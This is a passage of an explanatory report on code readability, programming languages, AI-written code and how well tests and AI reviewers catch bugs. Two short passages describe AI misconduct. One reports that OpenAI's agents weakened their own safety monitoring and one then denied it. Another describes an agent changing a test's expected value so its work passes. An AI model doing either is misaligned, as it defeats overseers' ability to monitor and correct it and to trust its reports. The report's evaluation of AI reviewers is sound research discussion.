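The experiment had only 11 to 13 people in each group, so Java could be somewhat better than Randomo without the experiment detecting it. The result therefore doesn't prove that Java's syntax is no better than random symbols, though people often cite it as proof. Java also wasn't significantly worse than Python. Quorum, which Stefik and Siebert designed themselves, did no better than Ruby and Python.

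Professional reviewers aren't beginners, and they read far more code than they write in six minutes. Their experience matters for symbols such as `==`, which tests whether two values are equal in most popular languages. Only one of the 48 people using Ruby, Python, Perl or Java got this right in the task that required it, while two thirds of those using Quorum correctly used its single `=`. A working programmer reads `==` easily, so this difference between the languages would disappear in a review.

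Stefik and Siebert's surveys are more relevant to the dispute about readability. Participants saw short pieces of code in nine languages, without being told which languages they were, and rated how intuitive each piece was from 0 to 10. Non-programmers gave Quorum the highest average, 5.5. Students who could program rated Java highest at 7.0, followed by C++ at 6.9, and gave Python only 5.2. Most of their experience was in C++, which resembles Java, and each additional year of it was associated with a C++ rating about half a point higher.

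These programmers evidently judged code by what they were used to. A team may therefore gain more from having reviewers who know its current language well than from switching to one that newcomers find easier. The Android data also support this, if growing expertise explains why Rust reviews became faster.

### Bugs in finished projects

If the programming language made a large difference to review, it should also affect how many bugs reach finished software. In the best-known attempt to measure this, Ray and colleagues (2014) studied 729 GitHub projects in 17 languages. They searched the descriptions of 1.5 million changes for words such as "bug", "fix" and "error", and counted the changes that seemed to repair a bug. Eleven languages had significantly more or fewer such changes than average. Many people took this as proof that functional and strictly typed languages produce better code.

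Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019) re-examined the same data in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* and found serious errors. Developers who checked a sample by hand disagreed with 36% of the "bug fix" labels. For example, the search had counted a change to "infix operators" as a bug fix because "infix" contains "fix". Some files counted as TypeScript were older than the language and actually held translations of human-language text, which also used the `.ts` ending. Eighteen of the projects were related to Bitcoin, and many of those were near-copies of one another.

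After Berger and colleagues had cleaned the data and allowed for wrong labels, four languages still stood out. Their estimates work out at roughly these differences from the average language, for projects of the same age, size and activity:

| Language | Changes that fix bugs |
|---|---|
| C++ | 17% more |
| Ruby | 8% fewer |
| Haskell | 11% fewer |
| Clojure | 14% fewer |

Berger and colleagues consider even these differences too small to matter much in practice. Projects in the same language vary so widely that the likely ranges of bug fixes for a C++ project and a Clojure project largely overlap. The four languages also don't fit the case for strict type checking very well. Haskell is very strict, but Ruby and Clojure by default check types only when the program runs. Haskell and Clojure are both functional languages, which gives some support to advocates of functional programming, but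 the programmers who use these languages may also be unusually experienced.

The number of bug fixes is an ambiguous measure of review. Good review lowers it, because a bug that a reviewer catches before the merge is never recorded as a fix in these data. But after the merge, someone has to notice a bug before it can be fixed, so a language that makes bugs easier to see may have more recorded fixes and look worse as a result.

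Data from Google's former programming contest, Code Jam, show how easily such comparisons can mislead. Furia, Torkar and Feldt (2023) analysed seven years of it in *Towards Causal Analysis of Empirical Software Engineering Data*. An ordinary statistical analysis linked Python with better results and Java with worse ones, and found no consistent pattern for C++. In a second model, built on their assumptions about what causes what, C++ helped, Python hurt, and Java made no consistent difference. In both analyses, language mattered little compared with factors such as the contestant's skill. Contestants were writing code under time pressure rather than reviewing it, but any comparison that doesn't assign languages at random can mislead in the same way, including Google's comparison based on its Android data.

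Furia and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison of eight languages, in which programmers solved the same small tasks in each. Program length differed strongly in half of the 28 pairs of languages, but how often the programs failed didn't differ strongly in any pair. A shorter program gives a reviewer less to read, but these results don't suggest that it is much more likely to work.

Languages seem to have a clearer effect on what kinds of bugs occur. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) covers 61,444 bugs from 559 open-source projects, all found by fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Most bugs in Java projects were of medium severity, while critical and high-severity bugs predominated in C, C++, Go, Python and Rust. These are shares of the bugs found in each language, not rates per line, so they don't show that Rust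 has as many serious bugs as C. Because tools found all the bugs, the data can't show what a reviewer would have noticed, but they suggest that reviewers should look for different things in different languages.

### A third more changes

Even if the language accounts for all of the 25% saving in review time in Android, a reviewer who reviewed 12 C++ changes a day could review only 16 in Rust, a third more. Eightfold growth like Anthropic's would give her 96 changes a day to review.

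The lower rollback rate would help more. Suppose a C++ team withdraws four changes a month. With eight times as many changes, it would withdraw 32 at the same rollback rate but only eight at a quarter of that rate, twice the original number. This assumes that people review the additional changes as carefully as Android's developers reviewed theirs, which they couldn't do with 96 changes waiting and time for only 16.

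## How readable AI-written code is, and whether agents need it to be

Much of a program's readability depends on its author rather than its language, and the author is now often an agent. Shavit predicts that agents' code will drift from human style until people can hardly read it. But Google, in its case for Go, assumes that code clear to people is also clear to agents. If that is right, readable code would be worth having even if people stopped reading it.

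### How to measure readability

The most direct way to measure readability is to ask people. In one dataset, 121 people rated short Java snippets from 1 to 5. Such ratings are slow to gather, and they measure how readable the code looks, not whether anyone understood it. They also depend on habit. The programmers in Stefik and Siebert's study preferred languages that resembled the one they knew.

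Structural metrics are easier to collect because a tool can calculate them. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which is one plus the number of decisions, such as `if`. The shop's function that returns a product's latest price contains one `if`, so it scores 2. The one-line version with the names `f` and `x` also scores 2, and it would do better on a count of lines. The Maintainability Index combines complexity with the number of lines and the number of operators and values, but it does not measure whether the names are meaningful.

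Learned scores combine the two approaches. Researchers collect human ratings, measure features such as line length, blank lines and the words in names, and fit a formula that predicts the ratings from the features.

Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, compared several of these scores on 1,100 pieces of code from six collections of human ratings. They also asked GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, for its opinion. The table shows how well each measure's ranking matched people's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

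| What the measure is based on | Short snippets, 121 raters | Snippets, share of "readable" votes | Average of all six collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and variety of the text | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Wording and structure | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Visual layout and other features | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol's opinion | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Wang and Barr's own formula | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

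The measures disagree partly because they assess different things, and partly because the collections differ. Some collections contain snippets of a few lines and others contain whole classes (groups of related functions), and the raters answered different questions. A formula that fits one collection can therefore fail on another. Wang and Barr's formula is the most consistent. Its features include how unlikely each name is in its context, as estimated by a small language model. But Wang and Barr chose the features using all six collections, which probably makes the formula's results look a little better than they are.

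One of their examples is a compact function that calculates the day of the week using a table of numbers, one for each month, hidden in the characters of a string. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible readability score, but it scored higher than at least 74% of the other samples on four established learned readability metrics.

GPT-6.1 Sol makes a different kind of mistake. People gave one three-statement snippet an average of 2.6 out of 5, and the model gave it 18 out of 20. The model identified a variable called `p`, unexplained true-or-false values and a very long last line, but took off very few points for them.

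### Similar scores, different faults

For short functions, AI models and people write about equally readable code, at least by these measures. In *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) gave 2,735 Python tasks to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6. Of these tasks, 1,000 came from real projects and the rest from LeetCode, a website with programming puzzles. Each task already had a human solution from before 2022, so AI was unlikely to have written it.

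Ye and colleagues scored both versions with their own learned formula. The AI version scored higher in 57% of the comparisons on tasks from real projects and 51% on puzzles. The formula misclassifies about a quarter of cases when separating code that people consider readable from code they don't, so these results are too close to show that either version is more readable.

The faults were less alike. Ye and colleagues chose the most readable of the five models' answers to each task, sampled 1,000 pairs, and labelled the faults in whichever version scored lower. These are the shares of all the faults they recorded:

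| Fault | In people's code | In AI code |
|---|---|---|
| Missing comments | 27% | 7% |
| Inconsistent style | 26% | 10% |
| Needless complexity | 19% | 33% |
| Redundant comments | 1% | 17% |
| Poor names | 10% | 15% |

People tend to leave things out, and models tend to put too much in. In the shop's code, a model's version of the original bug fix might look like this:

```python
# Check whether the list of prices is empty
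if not prices:
    # Return None because there are no prices
    return None
```

Both comments repeat the code. A reviewer would learn more from a comment that explained when a product can lack a price, or what the rest of the program should do with `None`.

Models also created several variables for the same purpose, called unfamiliar library functions without explanation, and inserted needless blank lines. Because Ye and colleagues picked the best of five answers, ordinary AI code probably has more faults than their sample. They also looked only at single functions, so they couldn't detect problems that appear only when many functions work together.

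### When agents tidy up

Agents rarely set out to make code more readable. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) searched the descriptions of nearly 1.4 million commits (recorded sets of changes) by agents for words such as "readability" and "clarity", and found them in only 0.3%. In a sample of the matching commits, 42% simplified complicated logic, compared with 18% of similar commits by people in earlier research. Needless complexity is the most common fault in AI code, so agents seem to work on the right problem when they do try to improve readability.

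Metrics suggest AI agents often make code less readable. In 403 commits by agents to Python code, the Maintainability Index fell in 56% of cases. Cyclomatic complexity rose in 43% and fell in 10%.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The median change in the Maintainability Index was a drop of 0.12 points on a 100-point scale, too small for a reader to notice. A commit that mentions readability may also add a feature, and new features usually make a program longer and more complex. Even a pure improvement can worsen the metrics. If an agent moves part of a long function into a new function with a helpful name, the program gains a few lines, and its total complexity rises by one because every function counts as at least one path. Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics may miss qualities such as clarity of intent, and they did not ask people to compare the code before and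 after.

### Bloat, but no drift so far

Agents' code gets worse when they keep extending it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 36 programs in three to eight steps each. At every step, an agent received a new requirement and the code from the previous step, but no record of the earlier conversation, so it had to build on its own earlier design.

Orlanski and colleagues tracked two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's total complexity that sits in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. To calculate it, they weight each function by multiplying its cyclomatic complexity by the square root of its length in lines. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 2 and 16 lines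 each. The large function contributes 200 and the small ones contribute 8 each, or 80 together, so erosion is 200 out of 280, or 71%.

Verbosity rose during 75.5% of the runs and erosion during 77%. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded as code from 473 open-source Python projects. The open-source code also deteriorated over time, but less often and more slowly.

Shavit predicts a different drift, in which training produces code that works brilliantly but that people can't follow. These agents wrote the kind of bloated code that people have complained about for decades, and even the best model passed all the tests at only 15% of the steps. Newer models didn't consistently write worse code. Verbosity fell from 50% to 32% between GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.5 but rose from 43% to 48% between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and later models may differ again.

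Nothing published so far shows agents moving away from human style. Horikawa and colleagues report that a 2025 study at the software company Atlassian found AI-written code about as readable as human-written code, and Ye and colleagues found much the same with newer models. But the usual readability measures might not detect such a shift, because researchers fitted them to ratings of ordinary code. The day-of-week function scored well on several of them, although it is very hard to read even though it works well.

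### Code without names

Whether agents would benefit from drifting depends on what they need from code. Researchers can find out by removing something that helps people and checking whether models do worse. Here is the shop's Rust function with its names replaced:

```rust
fn f1(v1: &[u32]) -> Option<u32> {
    if v1.is_empty() { return None; }
    let v2 = v1.len() - 1;
    Some(v1[v2])
}
```

The program behaves exactly as before, but nothing in it mentions prices. *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT could explain and improve solutions to programming puzzles, but gave no useful answers about the same solutions after similar changes (new names and some dummy code).

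Two years later, models coped better but still lost a lot. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked four models to summarise Python classes and had GPT-4o mark the summaries out of 100:

| Model | Original names | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 | 59 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86 | 66 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 87 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 88 | 77 |

When a class implementing the game Minesweeper kept its original names, GPT-4o recognised the game and explained how a player wins. Without those names, it described the code line by line, mentioning updates to a grid but not what the grid was for. Summaries of competition programs hardly changed, because these programs mostly use one- or two-letter names anyway, and a well-known algorithm is recognisable from its structure.

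Le and colleagues also asked models to predict what a program would output. Renaming usually affected their accuracy, even though names don't change the output. On complex classes, Qwen3-Coder's accuracy fell from 93% to 86% with neutral placeholders such as `var1`. With names made of look-alike characters, such as `l` and `1`, DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell from 90% to 69%.

Memorization explains part of this. When Le and colleagues changed the inputs to some competition programs, GPT-4o still gave the answer for the old inputs 13 times. It did so only twice when they also replaced the names in the code with misleading ones. The original names apparently triggered recall of code from its training data.

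People need good names too. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) found in an experiment that misleading names hurt comprehension whatever their length. In longer programs, readers could partly make up for uninformative names by using other clues, such as the structure of the loops.

### Familiar names and meaningful names

If models rely on memory, a name may help them because it is familiar, not because it is clear. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) with agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public Python projects. They replaced each project's own names with other plausible words, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere the agent looked.

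| Model | Solved with original names | Solved with new names | Extra input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 162% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 108% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 218% |

Reordering the functions in a file, or rewriting the code around the bug in another way, had less effect on how many problems the agents solved.

The agents needed more tokens mostly because they had to explore the code more. When Chen and colleagues made all their changes at once, more than 80% of the additional actions were searching, reading and trying things out. Agents usually navigate code by searching for text. In one problem, about a function in the web framework Django, an agent working with the original names guessed from the description what to search for and went almost straight to the right file. With the new names, it had to list files, inspect tests and build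 a small reproduction of the bug. It reached the same fix, but took 217 actions instead of 37.

Most of this extra work probably arose because the changes made familiar code unfamiliar. Each model could recall details of more than 65% of the problems before seeing any of the code. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 110 problems that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17% of them with or without the changes, and the changes increased its input tokens by 22%, compared with 255% on the older problems.

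Memory of the particular problems can't explain the smaller disadvantage that remains, and `LedgerSuite` is a worse name than `QuerySet` for a set of database queries. But 17% of 110 is only 19 problems, so the test could easily have missed a small drop in success. All the new names were also real words, and an agent searching a large project full of names like `v1` would have much less information to guide it.

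### Code without formatting

Models can do without much of the formatting that people rely on. This is the shop's function again, with its names intact but as little space as Rust allows:

```rust
fn last_price(prices:&[u32])->Option<u32>{if prices.is_empty(){return None;}let last=prices.len()-1;Some(prices[last])}
```

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, removed indentation, line breaks and spaces from small programs in four languages and asked ten models to fill in a missing part. On average, the models did about as well as before. DeepSeek-V3, for example, got 79.1% right with formatting and 80.0% without. The unformatted code used 24.5% fewer input tokens.

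The saving is smaller in ordinary code. In a random sample of 100,000 files per language, it was 13% to 15% for Java, C# and C++, and 4% for Python, where indentation is part of the syntax.

Gemini 1.5 did worse when Pan and colleagues removed only one kind of formatting, perhaps because partly formatted code is rarer than fully formatted or unformatted code. When they told it to write C++ without formatting, it also left out spaces that the language requires, and its success rate fell from 67% to 11%. The models tested are old, and newer ones may handle such instructions better.

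A team can keep its repository readable for people and still give models a compressed version. Pan and colleagues built a tool that removes formatting before a model reads the code and restores it afterwards, which takes less than a tenth of a second for a typical sample.

No tool can restore names as reliably as line breaks. In the version with `v1` and `v2`, the numbers could be prices, temperatures or ages. A model can guess from the surrounding code, and *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) examines how well models do this for Java programs with some names deliberately hidden. The paper leaves the question of whether the guesses help people understand the code to future tests with human readers. Token-saving languages that shorten names therefore discard information that both people and models use, whereas line breaks can be put back.

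### Tidy and messy projects

Clean structure, such as short functions that each do one job, seems to help weaker models more than stronger ones. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked models to tidy up Python competition programs without changing their behavior, then tested whether the programs still worked. They grouped the programs by CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 for how easily people can follow code.

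| Model or agent | Healthy programs broken | Unhealthy programs broken |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 19% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% |
| Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 5% |

The differences for Claude are small enough to be chance, though Borg and colleagues tested it on only 1,000 programs, compared with 5,000 for the other models. Claude Code also rarely broke programs, partly because it attempted only modest changes, often just renaming variables or adjusting the spacing. Two of the paper's four authors work at CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth, so they had an interest in finding that the score matters to AI.

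Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, ran a test closer to everyday work. They took six Java and Python projects and had agents write a second version of each, which did the same thing but was either much messier or much cleaner. They then gave Claude Code 33 tasks, ten times on each version. Claude Code passed 91% of the hidden tests on the clean versions and 92% on the messy ones. On the clean versions, it used 7% fewer input tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often.

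Even the 7% is uncertain. On the six control tasks, which involved only code that was the same in both versions, the agent used 4% more tokens on the "clean" side. Results for individual tasks also ranged from 47% fewer input tokens on clean code to 44% more.

Splitting code up helps an agent if it makes the relevant part easier to find. In one task, on a Java library, the messy version handled every kind of instruction in two functions of several hundred lines each. The clean version split each into about ten named functions, so the agent could search for the right one, and it used 35% fewer tokens. In a task on another project, the cleaning had left the central logic alone and added small functions around it. The agent had more places to look and used 8% more tokens.

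Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, and they used its code checker to define "clean". All their results come from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, because Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the tasks too often for them to compare its token use on clean and messy code. Each task was a single change, and Sonnet nearly always got it right. Messy code could do more damage on harder tasks, or when agents make dozens of changes that each add to the mess.

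### If nobody read the code

Seemann, who argued for strict checking of code that only machines write, described a thought experiment in July 2026 in which people no longer read or write code and models have their own language, which he calls LLaMe. Rules that exist because of human limits would then lose their purpose. For instance, programmers avoid copying code because someone may later fix a bug in one copy and overlook the others. If a model can reliably find every copy, duplication may do no harm.

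Seemann still thinks that some LLaMe code could be better than other LLaMe code. Even in machine code there are several ways to do the same thing, and some may be harder for a model to change or need more tokens. Models would have to find out which, because nearly all existing advice on good code is about human limits. He says he doesn't know whether this would ever become a problem. If it did, people might be unable to help, because they would no longer understand what was wrong with the code.

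The experiments partly answer the question for today's languages by showing that models and people have some of the same difficulties. An owner who cared only about cost would still want descriptive names and code an agent can search, even if no person ever looked at it. The owner would also keep some comments. Seemann points out that every program has rules its language can't express, and models will need a record of them as much as people do. In the shop's case, such a rule might be that a price taking effect next week doesn't count as the latest.

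Other aspects of readability mainly help people. A tool can easily add formatting whenever someone wants to read the code, but simplifying working code takes more effort because an agent has to do it. Orlanski and colleagues measured the effects of asking for better code by adding instructions about code quality to the agents' prompts. The first versions of the programs became up to a third less verbose, but the code then deteriorated as fast as it did without the instructions. Each step cost 12% more on average, and the share of correct solutions fell by 2.3 percentage points.

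The 12% increase already accounts for anything the agents saved by working on their own tidier code, so over these short projects the instructions added more than they saved. A company whose engineers review the code may still consider the increase small, since they spend so much of their time reading. A company where nobody reads the code would have little reason to accept the increase, and its agents' code could become harder to read simply because no one had asked for readable code.

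## Whether tests, proofs and AI reviewers can replace human reading

If a company stops reading its agents' code, it has to rely on something else to find the mistakes. The usual candidates are tests, AI reviewers and, for a few programs, mathematical proofs.

### Tests that an owner can read

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Programmers mostly write tests in the same language as the program, but some tools accept ordinary English in a fixed pattern. The owner of the online shop could settle the question about future prices like this:

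```gherkin
Scenario: A new price starts next week
  Given a notebook that costs £4 today
  And a price of £5 for it from next Monday
  When a customer opens the notebook's page
  Then the page shows £4
```

Each line has a short piece of code that carries it out, for example by adding the notebook to a test database or loading the page. If the page shows £5, the test fails, and the team can block the change automatically.

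Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, wants teams to write executable specifications, which state what a program must do and can be run as tests, before they bring in any AI reviewer. The test results don't depend on the information available to the model that wrote the code. The tests also protect the code later. If an agent tidying the code removes a check that looks unnecessary, the test that covers it will fail.

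The owner can read the scenario without knowing a programming language, but she can't tell from it whether the code behind the last line checks the price. If that code checks only that the page loads, the scenario passes with any price. She would also have to notice if an agent changed £4 to £5 to make its work pass. Open-source projects merged most of the changes agents made to tests without human review, so they could easily miss a change like that.

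Tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified came with tests that people had screened for fairness, and other researchers later wrote stronger ones. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that the stronger tests reject 18.6% of the 14,446 agent-written solutions that had passed the original tests.

Some of those rejections are unfair, because the stronger tests derive from each project's official fix and may require a detail that the problem description never mentioned, such as the wording of a message. Shen and colleagues had a model review 55 solutions they classed as wrong, and it flagged 32 where the description may not require what the failing test checks. Somebody who knows what the software is for has to decide whether the solution or the test is wrong.

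### AI reviewers and false alarms

An AI reviewer reads a code change and looks for problems without needing a list of cases. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) introduced a system that the company already ran on nearly all its own pull requests. When someone opens a pull request, several agents search it for bugs in parallel, with more agents assigned to larger changes. The system then checks their findings to filter out false alarms, ranks the rest by severity, and posts a summary with comments on particular lines. A person still has to approve the change. Reviews take about 20 minutes on average and generally cost $15 to $25.

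In one case, an engineer made a one-line change that looked routine. The system warned that it would break authentication, which checks who a user is. The engineer fixed the problem before the merge and said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it alone.

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that got substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted its agent-based code review system. Engineers marked less than 1% of the system's findings as incorrect. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* quotes an AI researcher, Nir Zabari, who complained that the company hadn't explained what each agent looks for or why the system is better than its competitors.

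The 1% is a measure of false alarms, and even for that it may be too low, since an engineer can ignore a bad finding without marking it. It reveals nothing about missed bugs. Suppose two AI reviewers examine code that contains 100 bugs:

| | Cautious reviewer | Talkative reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 10 | 100 |
| False alarms | 0 | 30 |
| Bugs found | 10 | 70 |
| Bugs missed | 90 | 30 |

The cautious reviewer scores perfectly on Anthropic's measure, yet a team that relied on it would ship 90 bugs. The share of pull requests with comments rose from 16% to 54%, but that doesn't show how many of the bugs in them were caught either.

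An AI reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 174 old pull requests from Python projects, each of which had introduced a bug that someone fixed later. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, made useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Some of its useful comments may have pointed out other real bugs, which the study didn't count toward that 8.1%. The best systems, which ran on the older models GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the known bugs.

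Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and worked out that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible if it had checked every change. All of these bugs had got past the company's engineers and its other checks, so catching a third is a real gain. Osmani suspects that they got through because code that fails in production often looks fine in the diff. But the AI reviewer would have missed the other two thirds, and an engineer would still have had to act on its warnings about the bugs it caught.

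### How many bugs they miss

The largest public measurement is *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* by Yang, He and colleagues (2026), researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. They gathered 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people had confirmed. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the merge, and people reported the rest afterwards. AI agents reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug, and Yang and colleagues checked whether the known bug was among the agent's top five findings.

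| Model | Found, of bugs that people caught before the merge | Found, of bugs that people noticed only later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 64% |

The average for the best available model rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months, so such figures date quickly. Anthropic's "roughly a third" is close to Opus 4.6's result on the bugs that people had missed. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about $3.

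The test measures how many known bugs the agents find, but not how many of their other findings are wrong, and Opus 5 listed about six findings per review. Anthropic's 1% figure has the opposite gap. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

Agents did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of files. They were much better at finding bugs that a reader could see in the diff than bugs that depended on other files, on knowledge of the project or on running the program. Human reviewers had the same difficulty with the shop's original fix, where the line that would crash was outside the diff. On 800 pull requests from two huge private codebases at one company, the detection rate fell by as much as 25.5%. There, 23% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, but that difference explains only a fifth of the gap.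 Models have probably seen much of the open-source code in training and none of the private code, which may explain some of the rest.

The programming language made no significant difference. Yang and colleagues covered Python, Rust, C#, Java and JavaScript or TypeScript, and think models know them all about equally well. If AI does most of the reviewing, a language that is easy for people to read may lose some of its advantage. A strict compiler keeps its advantage because the mistakes it rejects never reach a reviewer, which is also why this comparison can't show that advantage.

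Most failures came from misunderstanding the code. The agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of their runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in just 8% of their steps. Some relied too much on what the code's author said about it. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the author stated what a condition was supposed to do in both a code comment and the pull request description. The condition did something else, but every model approved the change.

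A person who relies on the author's description of the code can be misled, and an agent's account of its own work may be false. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Bugs that have already passed the tests

A team would normally run its tests first and give an AI reviewer whatever passes. Shen and colleagues tested this arrangement with 90 agent-written fixes to the web framework Django that had all passed the original SWE-bench tests. They classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, reviewed every fix at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could run code and write their own tests.

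Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong fixes. More effort helped:

| Model | Wrong fixes accepted at low effort | Wrong fixes accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

False alarms were again much rarer. Across all the settings, the models rejected a correct fix in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%.

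The 32 disputed cases make these results hard to interpret. If the problem description didn't require the behaviour that a fix lacked, a reviewer who accepted the fix may have been right. Without those cases, Shen and colleagues could no longer show that more effort reduced the errors. All the code also came from one project.

Still, AI reviewers may well do worse on code that has passed its tests, because tests remove the easier bugs. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, and the tests and the AI reviewer would each find 70 of them if used alone. If they missed bugs independently, the reviewer would find 70% of the 30 that the tests missed, and nine would remain. If the reviewer finds only half of those 30, 15 remain. That is half as many as either check would leave on its own, but multiplying the two miss rates would have underestimated how many remain.

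### Rules that the code doesn't contain

The overlap can be worse when the same model, or a similar one, writes the code and reviews it. One commenter quoted by InfoQ objected to Anthropic's system for this reason: "Claude is writing the code and Claude is reviewing it?" Zietsman similarly argues that without a specification, the reviewer can compare the code only with itself. If both models misinterpret what the program should do in the same way, the review will miss the error.

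In March 2026 he reported three small experiments on this. Each used five short Python functions with one planted bug apiece, and each AI reviewer examined every function five times.

The bugs in the first experiment were textbook mistakes, such as getting the leap-year rule for centuries wrong or counting one item too few. Claude found all of them every time. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, only about half of the participants found a comparable bug, the missing discount for customers at level 2. They had a longer change to review, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but an AI reviewer is clearly well suited to finding this sort of mistake.

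In the second experiment, the code was wrong only by the rules of a particular profession. Claude found three of the five bugs every time, and a fourth, a mistake about how investors' money dilutes a company's shares, in four of five reviews. It never found the fifth, in which a function estimated interest rates between two dates along a straight line instead of the curve bond traders conventionally use. Each time, Claude flagged the order of the dates as a possible problem but described the calculation as correct.

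Zietsman had to run this experiment twice. In the first run, the functions' docstrings stated the professional rules, so Claude could simply compare the code with them. He replaced them with neutral descriptions for the second run. The first run still suggests that one accurate sentence about a rule can give an AI reviewer what it needs to find a violation.

The third experiment used five new functions and reviewers from several companies. The numbers are successful reviews out of five:

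| What the code got wrong | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel that aircraft must keep in reserve | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When one gas-trading day ends and the next begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can't be a patient's main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The cost of electricity on a bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

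In the fuel function, Zietsman had swapped the reserves for jets (30 minutes) and piston aircraft (45 minutes). In all five reviews, Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule. A model that makes this mistake in review would presumably also write it into new code and then approve it. Gemini had the right figures, so review by a model from another company can help, but none of the four models got the medical rule right.

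With five functions per experiment, the percentages mean little. Zietsman chose the bugs to test his theory and planted them himself, so the experiments don't show how often such mistakes occur in practice or whether a model would miss a bug it had written. His executable specifications caught every bug, but he wrote each one knowing which bug it had to catch. He also had no human reviewers for comparison, and a programmer who knows nothing about aviation would surely miss the fuel bug too.

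The rules in these experiments had at least been published. The owner may never have written down the shop's rule that a price taking effect next week doesn't count as the latest, in which case training couldn't teach it to a model. A colleague who works with the prices every day might know the rule, and whether the code is in Go or Rust would make little difference to that.

### People who start from an AI review

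Yang and colleagues estimate that people and AI together would find 82.1% of the bugs in their collection. They built the collection so that half of the bugs were ones people had caught before the merge. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 percentage points. The estimate assumes that people would still catch their half if they saw the AI's findings.

The one controlled experiment on this suggests that AI reviewers might not be able to replace human reading. In 2024, Tufano and colleagues tested how AI help affects reviewers, using 72 code reviews. Developers did a third of the reviews with nothing to start from, a third starting from a ChatGPT review, and a third starting from a list of all the problems planted in the code, which the researchers falsely presented as an AI's work.

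| Starting point | Planted problems in the final review (median) | Different lines that reviewers commented on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 484 |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 371 |
| List of all the planted problems | 100% | 407 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers who started from those reviews ended up with 50%. They would have reached about 71% if they had searched as thoroughly as they did without help and had missed problems independently of ChatGPT. Instead, they kept most of what ChatGPT had found, concentrated on the lines it had pointed to, and added little of their own. Their reviews did include more minor problems.

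AI help didn't save developers significant time, even when they received the complete list, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. It didn't make them more confident either. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have submitted their own.

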